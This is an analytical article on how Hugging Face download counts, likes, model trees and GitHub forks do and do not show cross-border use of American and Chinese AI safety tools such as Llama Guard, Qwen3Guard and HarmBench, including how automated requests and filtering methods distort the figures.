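# Hugging Face downloads, model trees and GitHub forks as evidence of who uses AI safety tools across borders

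## What do the public figures count, and what would cross-border uptake mean?

AI safety tools are software and data that developers use to test AI systems or make them safer. Examples include a model that screens text for harmful content, and a list of dangerous requests to try on a chatbot, with code that scores the answers. Companies, universities and non-profit groups in the United States and China publish many such tools openly, and anyone can download, run and change them. Users don't have to tell the publisher what they did with them, so the public evidence of who uses a tool in another country comes mostly from the websites that host it, which show figures such as a download count for each item. Here, *safety artifact* means any published model, dataset or piece of code of this kind.

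One argument for publishing safety tools is that they can reach developers in a rival state without a treaty or any contact between governments. If an American laboratory releases a good filter for harmful text, a Chinese company can use it with its own chatbot, and an American company can do the same with a Chinese filter. Whether developers in the two countries actually do this is a factual question, and outsiders can answer it only if they can observe the use. Someone who suspects that most published tools are downloaded abroad but never used needs the same evidence.

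### The platforms and their figures

Hugging Face is a company based in New York whose platform, the Hub, hosts AI models, datasets and small demonstration programs that run in the browser. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder that keeps its past versions. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, model repositories also have model cards, which describe a model's limitations and biases. Beside the card, the public can see the number of downloads in the last month, the number of likes from users, and the model tree, which shows the models that other people have derived from this one. Hugging Face counts a request for one of a few designated files as a download, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Users can like a model with one click, and in a review of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) treats likes as a sign of attention that does not always reflect usage.

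ModelScope is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face Hub. Alibaba started it with the China Computer Federation. EHangzhou's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026), an article on the Hangzhou government's site, calls it the largest open-source model community in China. According to Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing arm, developers can test a model there online for free, download it, train it further and deploy it. ModelScope keeps its own download counts, separate from the Hub's, which matters a good deal here because China blocks the Hub.

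GitHub hosts program code. Its public figures are stars (bookmarks or signs of approval), forks (copies of a repository under another account), watchers (accounts that asked to be notified of changes) and open issues, which are mostly unresolved bug reports and questions. An index of open-source projects can reproduce these figures for a safety repository, along with its licence and the date of its last change, as Ecosyste.ms does in its *HarmBench* entry. None of the three platforms publishes a breakdown of its counts by users' country.

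### Guard models, judges, test sets and evaluation code

A guard model classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Developers place it in front of a chatbot, behind it, or both. Llama Guard 3 8B, from the American company Meta, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 language model, with about eight billion parameters, that Meta trained further for this task. It outputs a verdict and, if the verdict is "unsafe", lists which of fourteen hazard categories the text falls under. PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a page in the documentation of a language-software library from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduces Meta's description of the model in full. Meta lists eight supported languages there (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), and Chinese is not among them. A company in Beijing that used the model to screen a Chinese-language chatbot would therefore be using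 it outside the range Meta supports, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting Chinese interest in it.

Llama Guard 3 8B is also a gated model. Meta releases the files only to users who accept its licence and fill in a form.

Alibaba's counterpart is Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that support 119 languages and dialects. They come in three sizes, the largest about as big as Llama Guard 3 8B. One variant judges a complete prompt or answer. The other judges an answer word by word as a chatbot produces it, so an operator can cut it off partway. Both add a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the setting, and an operator can decide whether to treat that label as safe or unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen Team released the models without a gate, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

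Each of these models reflects its maker's idea of harm. Meta has a category for false information about how elections work, while the Qwen Team has one for "politically sensitive topics", which it defines as deliberately false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. A foreign developer may want to change such categories before relying on the model, or may ignore them.

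HarmBench, a benchmark for automated red teaming, covers the remaining kinds of artifact. Automated red teaming means using programs to attack a model and find out where its safeguards fail. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), from the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft, present a test dataset of 510 harmful behaviours, such as producing malware or reciting copyrighted text. In their evaluation code, an attack method turns each behaviour into test prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge classifies each answer by whether the model did the harmful thing. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts for which it did. For most behaviours the judge is a language model, called a *judge classifier*; for copyrighted text the code instead matches the output against the original. Hugging Face's *Classifiers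 for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench* lists three judge classifiers, which are available separately and have their own download counts.

HarmBench's use is hard to track because people can take different parts of it from different places. A researcher who runs the whole benchmark will probably copy the code from GitHub and download a judge model from Hugging Face. One who wants only a judge may never use GitHub, and one who pastes the list of behaviours into a private test suite may not add to any public count.

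### From retrieval to use

People often use "adoption" to mean any of five different events: someone downloads a tool, tries it, uses it in research, puts it into a product, or modifies it. Only the last four are uptake, meaning actual use.

The Hub's main figure tracks retrieval, which is just the arrival of files on a machine. Analysts rely heavily on this figure. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models in general, uses cumulative Hugging Face downloads as its "primary adoption signal", supplemented by derived models, benchmark results and data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers pay to use models that others run. The choice is understandable, since nearly every model on the Hub has a download count and few have a better measure of adoption. But an engineer who downloads Llama Guard 3 8B, reads the licence and deletes the folder adds as much to the count as one who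 builds a product on it.

A trial is publicly visible only if the person writes it up. *Llama-Guard-3-8B NPU 适配验证* (roughly, "checking that the model works on an NPU", a type of AI chip), by ggg_0963, a user of the Chinese code-hosting platform GitCode, describes running Llama Guard 3 8B on an Ascend processor from the Chinese company Huawei. This is very clear evidence that somebody in the Chinese developer community ran an American guard model, but two details weaken this evidence a little. The user took the files from an account named LLM-Research on ModelScope, so the trial may not have added to the count on Meta's Hub page. The tests also had nothing to do with safety, since the user never asked the model whether a text was harmful. Instead, the user asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of France, write some code, translate a phrase and do a sum, then gave it a multiple-choice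 science exam, on which it scored about as well as random guessing would. The user wanted to know whether the chip works, and the low score didn't matter for that purpose because the same model did no better on an ordinary graphics chip.

Research use is easier to see because researchers publish papers that name their institutions. The Qwen Team ran Llama Guard 3 8B on seven sets of English prompts, one of them from HarmBench, and printed its scores next to those of their own models. This shows researchers at a Chinese company using two American safety tools. They used HarmBench for its full purpose, which is to test models. Their use of Llama Guard was more limited, because they ran it as a baseline for comparison and not as a filter for a Chinese chatbot. The Qwen Team also writes that guard models such as Llama Guard are "widely adopted as filtering mechanisms", but they support this only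 by citing the papers that introduced those models, and they give no figures for use.

Deployment is the event that matters most for a guard model, and it is the hardest to observe. Outsiders know that Qwen3Guard powers a commercial safety service on Alibaba's cloud because Qwen mentioned it in the launch announcement; download figures would not have revealed it. Customers can also use a hosted model without downloading it. Cloudflare, an American internet-infrastructure company, runs Meta's model on its own machines and charges by the amount of text, according to its *llama-guard-3-8b* page. Microsoft Azure also offers the model outside the Hugging Face Hub, as its *Llama-Guard-3-8B* entry shows. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face cautions that activity on the Hub does not measure private deployments or use through such paid interfaces.

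Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a product or service containing Llama material to display "Built with Llama" on a related website or in the documentation. In principle, one could search Chinese products for the phrase, but it does not distinguish the guard model from other Llama models, and a company that runs the filter only on internal systems does not have to display it.

Modifying a tool leaves a public trace when the person who changed it also publishes the result. TensorBlock's *Llama-Guard-3-8B-GGUF* is a quantized version of Meta's model, with weights stored at lower precision so that it runs on smaller hardware. It has its own Hub page and download count, and a place in a model tree. Code changes can leave a similar trace on GitHub, where an organisation with the account name AlignmentResearch forked HarmBench to get R2D2 to run. R2D2 is the benchmark's method for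 training a model to resist attacks. Most forks don't explain why they were made, but the organisation stated the purpose of this one in the repository's description, which Ecosyste.ms' *HarmBench* entry for the fork preserves.

Much adaptation appears in neither Hugging Face's model trees nor GitHub's fork counts. PaddleNLP's developers rewrote Meta's sample code to call their own library. Somebody copied Meta's code for the original Llama Guard to OpenI, a platform of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and OpenI's *Llama Guard* page still carries Meta's download instructions. GitHub does not count a copy on another site as a fork. In the opposite direction, the American organisation Mozilla.ai supports Alibaba's guard model in any-guardrail, its library for running safety filters. Its documentation page, *Qwen3Guard*, explains how to use the model but does not show whether any user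 of the library has switched it on. A company that retrains a guard model on its own data and keeps the result in-house leaves no public trace.

### The publisher's country and the downloader's country

Suppose an engineer in Shanghai downloads Llama Guard 3 8B. The publisher's country is the United States, where Meta has its headquarters. The downloader's country is China, where the request came from, though the request may well go through another country because the Hub is blocked in China. A chart that sorts downloads by publisher's country counts this download under the United States, as it would if the engineer were in Chicago.

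Downloads of a country's models are easy to confuse with downloads by people in that country, because the same phrase can describe either. When Hugging Face writes of "China surpassing the U.S. in monthly downloads", it means that models from China drew more downloads than American models, wherever the requests came from, not that Chinese developers downloaded more than American ones. That figure doesn't show whether a Chinese guard model has any American users. Nor would a total for all downloads by people in China show that Llama Guard reaches them, since they might be downloading only Chinese models, or American models unrelated to safety. Evidence of cross-border reach would have to count downloads of a particular artifact from another country, such as requests for Llama Guard that came from China.

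Publishers have trouble finding out who uses their models. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Analytics for model downloads*, James asked who was using a heavily downloaded model that his organisation had published. A reply on Hugging Face's behalf said that the company did not log which user downloaded which model, for privacy reasons. James answered that when people asked how others were using the model, "I have no way of answering".

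Some publishers can now get country data that the public figures leave out. Hugging Face offers anonymised logs of individual requests as an extra for customers on one of its most expensive plans, and its *Publisher Analytics* page lists country and region among the columns. Meta has another source in the access form for Llama Guard 3 8B, which asks applicants for their country, affiliation (such as an employer) and job title, and records a location from their internet address. Meta could therefore probably count the applicants who gave China as their country. The model's public page shows only one worldwide number.

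## What event does one Hugging Face download record?

A model repository holds many files, and publishers often split a large model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) across several of them. Hugging Face counts only downloads of designated files, which it calls query files, because counting every file could add a dozen downloads when one person fetches a complete model. The usual query file is `config.json`, a short text file that describes how the model is built. Three similar files, `config.yaml`, `hyperparams.yaml` and `meta.yaml`, also count by default.

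Qwen's repository for one version of Qwen3Guard holds about 8 gigabytes of files, of which the query file, `config.json`, makes up 1.5 kilobytes. Under the default rule, requesting only `config.json` counts as a download, but fetching all of the weights without it does not.

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers as they answer requests, so users' software doesn't have to report anything. It counts both GET requests, which ask the server to send a file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for information about the file, such as its size and version. A program can therefore add to a model's downloads without receiving any part of the model. Hugging Face also tells publishers that download figures "are not deduplicated by user", so one person who makes ten counted requests adds ten downloads.

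Some software never reads `config.json`, so the maintainers of a library (ready-made code for loading and running models) can register a different query file. For the nemo library, the Hub counts downloads of files whose names end in `.nemo`. Anyone can propose such a rule by submitting a change to Hugging Face's public code.

The Hub has special counting rules for GGUF files and for diffusers models. GGUF is a format that packs a whole model into one file, and the Hub counts requests for every GGUF file. TensorBlock's quantized copy of Llama Guard 3 8B is a series of GGUF files, each holding the same model at a different precision. Most users take one file and add one download, but someone who copies the entire repository adds one for each file. Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. For these models, the Hub counts an index file that the library reads, plus any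 weight files in the top folder, which people often download by hand for use in other programs. It ignores weight files in subfolders because the library fetches those along with the index file, and a single download would otherwise count several times.

For datasets, the Hub counts everything that one internet address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. A researcher who fetches forty files of test prompts in a minute adds one download. Two colleagues who share an office connection may also add only one, whereas each would count separately for a model. Before September 2024, Hugging Face counted how often people loaded a dataset with the company's Python library and missed anyone who downloaded the files by hand. A rise or fall in a dataset's downloads around that date could therefore be due to the new method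 alone. Because datasets and models are counted differently, a chart that ranks a safety dataset against a guard model by downloads doesn't mean much.

### Loading the same model again

Under the usual settings, later loads of a model appear to add to its download count, even though a developer's machine normally keeps the files on disk after the first download. This makes a big difference because a developer may load a model hundreds of times while working on a program. One reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* asserts instead that later loads read the stored copy and add nothing.

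Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows how its Python library fetches files from the Hub. When a program asks for a query file such as `config.json` without naming an exact version, the library first sends a HEAD request to the Hub. The reply contains a fingerprint of the current file. If a file with that fingerprint is already on disk, the library uses it. Otherwise, it sends a GET request for the contents. A first download therefore involves two requests for the query file, and each later load from disk involves one. Under Hugging Face's stated rule, all of these requests count as downloads.

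| How the program asks for `config.json` | Requests to the Hub |
|---|---|
| First time on this machine | 2 (HEAD, then GET) |
| Again, with default settings | 1 (HEAD) |
| Again, naming the exact version by its full identifier | 0 |
| Again, in offline mode | 0 |

The library also uses the stored copy when it cannot reach the Hub, and comments in the code list a firewall among the possible reasons. A machine in China that already has Llama Guard on disk could keep using it despite the block without adding to the download count.

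This code predates version 1.0 of the library, but many people still use the older versions. According to the *huggingface-hub* page on pepy.tech, which tracks downloads of Python software, version 0.36.2 was the most downloaded version in the quarter to May 2026, with 14.7% of the total, although the newer 1.x versions had more downloads combined.

An older forum exchange also suggests that loading a model raises its download count. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why a newly uploaded private model already had about 11 downloads when its owner had only viewed its page. A Hugging Face employee replied that `from_pretrained`, the standard command for loading a model, raised the counter. Hugging Face's own service for trying out models on their pages ran this command in the background, so at least at that time, the count could include the company's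 own activity. The employee offered to see whether those loads could be excluded.

### Use that adds nothing

The opposite error, undercounting, is at least as large, because an organisation can download a model once and then copy it internally many times. Dragonfly, an open-source system first built to distribute software at Alibaba's scale, makes such copies. Madduri's *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* describes a cluster of 200 machines that all need the same 130-gigabyte model. If each machine downloads its own copy, the Hub sends 26 terabytes. With Dragonfly, one machine downloads the model and the others pass pieces of it among themselves, so the Hub sends about 130 gigabytes, or 99.5% less.

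Madduri calculated these figures for a hypothetical cluster, and they describe traffic, not download counts. The count would probably fall steeply too, because 200 machines using Hugging Face's library separately would send 400 requests for `config.json` on their first load, while a single fetch would need only two. But Dragonfly's own download tool sends a HEAD request to check a file before getting it. If every machine did that, the count would fall much less than the traffic.

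Hosted services lower the count further. Cloudflare's version of Llama Guard 3 8B, or Alibaba Cloud's service built on Qwen3Guard, could use one stored copy of the model to protect millions of people.

The Hub can also miss many of a model's downloads. In the thread about the figures stuck at zero, the publisher of two models had waited months for the first download to appear, even though both repositories contained a `config.json`. Hugging Face's support staff traced the problem to the "colpali" tag on the models' pages, and the count worked once the publisher removed it. The tag probably made the Hub look for another library's query file, though nobody in the thread confirmed this. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, another publisher solved a similar problem by adding a `config.yaml` file and making the model's users load it.

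This also affects safety tools. The page for *ProbGuard*, a research model that tries to predict whether a chatbot's answer is about to become unsafe, shows a dash instead of a download count, with the note "Downloads are not tracked for this model". A table of guard models should record this as missing data rather than zero.

Some publishers address the problem in code. Software Mansion's *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()* documents a function that only raises the Hub's counter when an app fetches a file from one of the company's own repositories. This may well be a reasonable fix if the files its apps need are not query files. By the stated rule, though, any program could also raise a public model's count by repeatedly requesting its `config.json`, unless Hugging Face filters out such requests.

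### Monthly and all-time totals

The figure on a model's page covers the last 30 days. Hugging Face also keeps an all-time total, but programs that collect data from the Hub have to request it by name (`downloadsAllTime`), according to *Model download statistics*, another forum thread. The monthly figure can fall because each day's requests drop out 30 days later. If a company loads a guard model 100,000 times in one week of testing, the model looks popular for a month and then appears to lose users.

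Some all-time download totals on Hugging Face fell in June 2026, although a cumulative count should never decrease. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) draws on one user's daily records of the totals for popular models. Between 8 and 13 June, the total for Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, fell 8.6%, from 19,704,972 to 18,001,904. The total for a larger Qwen model fell 3.6%, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, fell 10.4%. Nobody had deleted or renamed the repositories.

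Another participant suggested several possible causes, including a correction of old data, new filtering of bots and a bug, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which it was. Hugging Face's Wauplin later replied that it was a "known issue" the team was working on, but didn't give the cause. The participant who suggested the causes also described the counting rule much as Hugging Face's 2024 documentation does, so the rule had apparently not changed by then.

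This is a problem for anyone who relies on cumulative downloads, as *The ATOM Report* does for its main measure of adoption. That study came out in April, before the recorded falls. An analyst who repeated its method in mid-June would have found fewer total downloads for these three models than a week earlier. The losses also differed between models, so two models with similar totals could have switched ranks without any new downloads. The participant advised recording a fall as a revision of the counter, not as negative downloads, which seems right. But a revision may also happen on a day when the total still rises, and then nobody outside Hugging Face would notice it.

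### The figures for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard

Both guard models have `config.json`, the default query file. The Qwen3Guard repository described above contains it, and Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a list of changes to Meta's repository, includes an edit to it. Unless a special rule applies to these models, their download figures count requests for that file.

Public copies of Hub pages give monthly download figures for particular dates. The figure for Llama Guard 3 8B comes from *llama*, a list of Llama models made by the Hub user 5OUNDWAVE5. That list also includes Prompt Guard 86M, a small Meta model that detects attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The later figure for Prompt Guard 86M comes from Meta's data record *Prompt-Guard-86M*. The other figures come from the pages where Meta, TensorBlock and Qwen publish their models.

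| Model | Downloads in the last 30 days | Likes | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | about 114,000 | 146 | January 2025 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, TensorBlock's GGUF copy | 38 | – | April 2025 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | about 12,100 | 96 | March 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 1,334,225 | – | 11 June 2026 |
| Prompt Guard 86M | about 9,030 | 204 | January 2025 |
| Prompt Guard 86M | 4,494,080 | 399 | 9 September 2026 |

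This table doesn't show that Alibaba's guard model is more than ten times as popular as Meta's. The two figures are about seventeen months apart, and they compare a model of eight billion parameters with one of 0.6 billion, which needs much less compute and is therefore easier to load casually. Only Llama Guard is gated. Qwen3Guard's downloads are also spread over several repositories, since each size and variant has its own page and count.

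Prompt Guard is the odd one. Its monthly downloads rose about 500-fold in twenty months, while its likes did not quite double. According to Meta's record, access to the model requires manual approval, which means that Meta decides on applications for access instead of letting in everyone who accepts the terms. Meta is very unlikely to have approved millions of new users in a month. A much smaller number of approved accounts loading the model again and again would explain the figure better, and a few widely used programs that load it whenever they start might be enough. (Hugging Face's documentation doesn't explain whether a request that the Hub refuses still counts. If it does, some of the 4.5 million may have come from people who never got the model at all.)

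The Qwen Team tested Llama Guard 3 8B on seven sets of English prompts, and the number of downloads this added depends on how they ran the test. Suppose they used Hugging Face's library with its default settings and each load asked for `config.json` once. Loading the model once and running all seven sets would have added two downloads. Restarting the program for each set on the same machine would have added eight, two for the first load and one for each of the other six. Renting a new cloud machine for each set would have added fourteen. Using a copy already on Alibaba's servers could have added none. The number of prompts makes no difference in any of these cases.

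The actual number of requests per load may be higher, because software can request the same file more than once. Qwen's example code for Qwen3Guard calls `from_pretrained` twice, once for the tokenizer (which splits text into word fragments) and once for the model. If both calls request `config.json`, the first run of the example adds three downloads and each later run adds two.

By the same arithmetic, the 1,334,225 downloads of Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B could come from about 667,000 first-time downloads at two requests each, or from about 1,850 machines that each reloaded a stored copy once an hour for 30 days. A handful of companies could own that many machines.

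## How much of the count comes from automated requests?

Automated pulls probably make up most of the count for the most heavily downloaded models. An automated pull is a download request that software makes on a schedule or trigger, without a person choosing the model at that moment. Hugging Face doesn't publish separate counts for automated requests and deliberate ones, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from odd patterns in the platform's totals and from researchers who have tried to remove automated requests from the count.

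### Tests, servers and scrapers

Many programming teams use continuous integration, which runs a series of tests every time the code changes. The tests usually run on a temporary machine that starts out empty, so if a test needs a model, the machine downloads it each time unless the team has saved a copy.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers, has to load a model in its tests, so its test system keeps downloading OPT-125M, which is small enough to load quickly. Hardly anyone uses OPT-125M for anything else. Longpre and colleagues don't estimate how many downloads the tests add.

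Servers also generate automated requests. A company that runs a guard model on rented machines may add machines at busy hours and drop them at night, and each new machine may have to download the model. Twenty new machines every morning would add 1,200 downloads in 30 days if each made two requests when first loading the model. These downloads reflect real deployment, since the guard model screens customers' text, but the count doesn't distinguish them from downloads by vLLM's tests. Removing all automated downloads from the count would also remove much of the evidence that companies use the model in products.

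Scrapers, programs that collect data from a website in bulk, can also add downloads. A scraper that only reads the displayed totals, like the one behind *The ATOM Report*, shouldn't affect the count. One that fetches every model's `config.json` to study how the models are built would add at least one download to each, or about three million across the Hub.

Coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) increase the amount of testing even when they never visit the Hub. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents drafted 110 million pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub in September, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period. Many projects run their tests on every pull request, so a model that those tests load will gain downloads as agents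 draft more pull requests.

### A few models take nearly all downloads

Hugging Face published a review of open models on 14 August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Of the 2.96 million public models on the Hub, 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The AI Wire and the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) both give these figures, the latter in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) (roughly, "For seven months, American open models have been copying China's homework").

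Downloads could be concentrated in a few models simply because those models are very popular, so which models lead is better evidence of automation. None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and thirteen dated from 2022. One small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare passages by meaning, and it often runs inside search tools whose users have never heard of it. It was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months but had only 5,156 likes. That is about 43,000 monthly downloads per like, so most of the requests almost certainly came from programs reloading it.

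Downloads are unequal even among the most popular models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that, among the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026, the top ten accounted for 24.8% of the group's downloads and the top hundred for 53.4%. A change in how a few programs load their models could therefore change the Hub's total download count.

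### Coding agents on the Hub

Hugging Face said AI agents were "becoming a major force on the Hub" when it announced its August review, in a post that the Chinese site traeai reproduced. It is hard to tell from the published data how large a force they are.

Since April 2026, Hugging Face's Python library has labelled requests that come from inside a coding agent. Hugging Face publishes each agent's share of the labelled requests, but not the exact number of labelled requests or their share of all traffic. It mentions "tens of millions of requests so far", which include searches and uploads as well as downloads. That is small compared with the 1.55 billion downloads of a single embedding model, so labelled agents can account for only a small part of the Hub's total.

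The labels miss some agent activity. They cover only requests made through the Python library, which detects an agent from the settings of the machine it runs on. If an agent writes a test that later runs on an ordinary test server, the resulting downloads probably carry no label.

Some agents also make far more Hub requests per user than others. In May, the command-line version of the coding tool Cursor accounted for 15.4% of labelled requests and 7.0% of users, while Google's Antigravity accounted for 1.7% of requests and 6.8% of users. The average Cursor command-line user made about nine times as many requests as the average Antigravity user. Hugging Face interprets a high request share with a low user share as a small group running heavy automated pipelines.

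Month-to-month changes are less reliable. The share of labelled requests from Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 67.8% in April to 6.4% in May, then rose to 44.4% by July. Hugging Face warns that the April figures reflect the gradual introduction of the labels. In May, nearly 60% of labelled requests came from agents without a registered name, and some of those may have been Claude Code under an unrecognised label.

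*Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) ("Hugging Face's latest report"), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), summarises a further review that Hugging Face published on 30 November. According to the review, about one in seven new repositories in September came from software that identified itself as an agent. This figure covers uploads, so it doesn't show how many downloads agents make, but agents are also adding to the models and datasets that researchers have to sort through.

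### Counting each user once a day

Longpre and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to filter out automated downloads. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The study covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For the 200 most-downloaded models of each week (2,875 in total), trained annotators also recorded details such as how developers made each model and what data they used to train it.

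The team's first filter counts at most one download of a model per user per day, to remove repeated loading by the same program. Suppose ten test pipelines load a guard model 200 times a day for 30 days, and 500 people load it once each. For simplicity, each load here adds one download.

| | Raw count | Filtered, each pipeline keeps one address | Filtered, every run gets a new address |
|---|---|---|---|
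| Ten pipelines | 60,000 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 500 people | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 60,500 | 800 | 60,500 |

People account for less than 1% of the raw count. If each pipeline always uses the same internet address, the filter raises people's share to 62.5%. If the pipelines run on rented machines that get a new address each time, and Hugging Face identifies users by address, the filter removes nothing. Real pipelines probably fall between these two cases. Longpre and colleagues don't explain in their methods section how they told users apart, so the filter's effect on any one model is hard to judge.

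The filter also discards some real use. An office of fifty engineers behind one address may count only once, as may a company that starts a hundred guard servers in a day. The filtered count is also not a number of users, since someone who loads the model every day for a month adds thirty to it.

A rough comparison suggests that repeated loading is very common. In Friedman's snapshot, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 models, so the total was about 2.8 billion. These figures appear to cover the usual 30 days, because the model's 1.55 billion downloads in seven months average 221 million a month. The 3,000 models therefore drew more raw downloads in about one month of 2026 than Longpre and colleagues counted for 851,000 models in five years, when the monthly average was about 35 million. The Hub grew quickly in between, so the ratio doesn't give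 the automated share, but growth alone is unlikely to explain an eighty-fold difference in monthly downloads.

### Excluding rarely downloaded and old models

The second filter excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, on the assumption that hardly anyone except the developer uses them. It cut the sample from 1.88 million models to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of downloads, so a study of the whole market loses very little.

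The loss could matter for safety tools. If a laboratory in Beijing published a version of Llama Guard retrained to handle Chinese text, and three other laboratories adopted it, that would be excellent evidence that an American safety tool is useful in China. But with perhaps forty downloads, the model would disappear from the data. TensorBlock's quantized copy of Llama Guard, with 38 downloads in a month, could also fall below the limit.

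Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, but Hugging Face's figure of 85.6% below 200 implies that only about 426,000 had reached that level a year later. Lifetime totals shouldn't fall, and deduplication should have made the earlier number smaller. Deleted models and the unexplained drop in all-time totals in June 2026 could account for some of the difference, but the two studies may just define a download differently. Combining their figures to measure growth would be unwise.

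Longpre and colleagues' third filter, the Rolling Window Filter, counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They added it because models from before 2023 still had suspiciously many downloads after the other filters. They attribute these downloads to outdated software that keeps loading old models without really using them, and argue that a better or more efficient replacement usually appears within a year. The filter works well for OPT-125M because it ignores all downloads after the model's first year.

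But a company that has tested a guard model on its own product may have good reason to keep it for more than a year, because replacing it would mean checking which harmful messages the new model misses and which harmless ones it blocks. Meta released Llama Guard 3 8B in July 2024, so the third filter excludes all of its downloads after July 2025, however many companies still rely on it.

The same filter does not remove automated downloads of new models. Prompt Guard 86M had about 4.5 million monthly downloads in September 2026, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had about 1.3 million in June. The filter would reduce Prompt Guard's figure to zero because of the model's age and leave Qwen3Guard's unchanged, even if software made nearly all the requests for both. Longpre and colleagues designed the filter to show trends across the market, and it is unsuitable for comparing two guard models of different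 ages.

### Removing unusual days

*The ATOM Report* has no internal records of individual requests, so it cannot remove repeated loads by the same user. Instead, it finds days with unusual download counts using the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of a set of numbers. For example, if a model has fewer than 1,990 downloads on a quarter of days and more than 2,010 on another quarter, the interquartile range is 20. The report multiplies this range by 2.5, which gives 50. In the usual form of this test, any day with fewer than 1,940 or more than 2,060 downloads would then be an outlier.

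This filter removes sudden bursts, such as a faulty program requesting a model a million times in one afternoon, but not steady automation. The ten pipelines in the earlier example add 2,000 downloads every day, so no day stands out and all 60,000 remain. If the 500 people all downloaded the model on the same day, perhaps after a news story about it, that day would have 2,500 downloads and the filter would mark it as an outlier. It would then remove some or all of the human downloads and keep the automated ones.

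The filter also covers only data up to 10 July 2025. After that, *The ATOM Report* adds unfiltered monthly increases to the filtered total. Alibaba's Qwen models had 325.4 million cumulative downloads in September 2025 and 942.1 million the following March, so at least 65% of the later total is unfiltered. Meta's Llama models went from 323.7 million to 476.0 million over the same months, so the equivalent minimum is 32%. Qwen did release more new models and may well have gained more users, but the two totals were not filtered to the same extent.

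### Why small guard models are especially exposed

*The ATOM Report* warns that automated pipelines, bots and repeated pulls inflate download counts most for small models. A test that runs hundreds of times a day needs a model that loads quickly and preferably runs without an expensive chip. Developers may also use one small model to stand in for every model with the same internal design, which would give extra downloads to the first small model of a new design. Across the Hub, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size.

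Guard models are an extreme case because they usually run inside a larger program, which loads them whenever it starts, whereas a person might download a general-purpose model just to talk to it. The program's tests may also load the guard model, and a library that supports several guard models, such as Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, might load each of them in its own tests.

A small amount of automation can produce download counts as high as those of some guard models. One test pipeline that runs 200 times a day on machines with no saved copy of the model, with two requests per run, adds 12,000 downloads in 30 days. Llama Guard 3 1B had about 12,100 downloads in the month to March 2026. There is no evidence that one pipeline was responsible, but the download count alone cannot rule it out.

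The ratio of downloads to likes is a rough warning sign. In January 2025, Llama Guard 3 8B had about 780 monthly downloads per like and Prompt Guard had 44. By September 2026, Prompt Guard had about 11,300, much closer to the embedding model's 43,000. A ratio that high is a good reason to suspect reloading, but it doesn't show whether the downloads come from a large company's servers or from a test that nobody has updated.

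Automated requests can also make a model seem more widely used in a country than it is. Suppose an American library's tests load Qwen3Guard, a Chinese safety model, on American machines several times a day. Even a perfect breakdown of downloads by country would then show heavy American demand, though perhaps no American product uses the model.

*The ATOM Report* partly corrects for model size with its Relative Adoption Metric, which compares each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size and time since release. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, which would not have been clear from comparing their raw counts with those of much smaller models. A similar metric for guard models would be fairer than ranking them by raw downloads, but a small model could still score highly because one automated pipeline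 loaded it often.

### Deliberate inflation

A publisher could easily inflate its own download count unless Hugging Face filters out repeated requests. A script that made one request a second would add 2,592,000 downloads in 30 days, almost twice the June figure for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. Daily deduplication would reduce that total to 30 if the script kept the same address. The outlier filter would miss the extra downloads once the script had run steadily for a while.

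Good evidence that anyone has deliberately inflated Hub download counts is hard to find. Longpre and colleagues use "inauthentic" for downloads by automatic software that loads models without using them, and they don't accuse publishers of fraud. GitHub has a documented trade in fake stars, but that doesn't establish that anyone sells Hub downloads.

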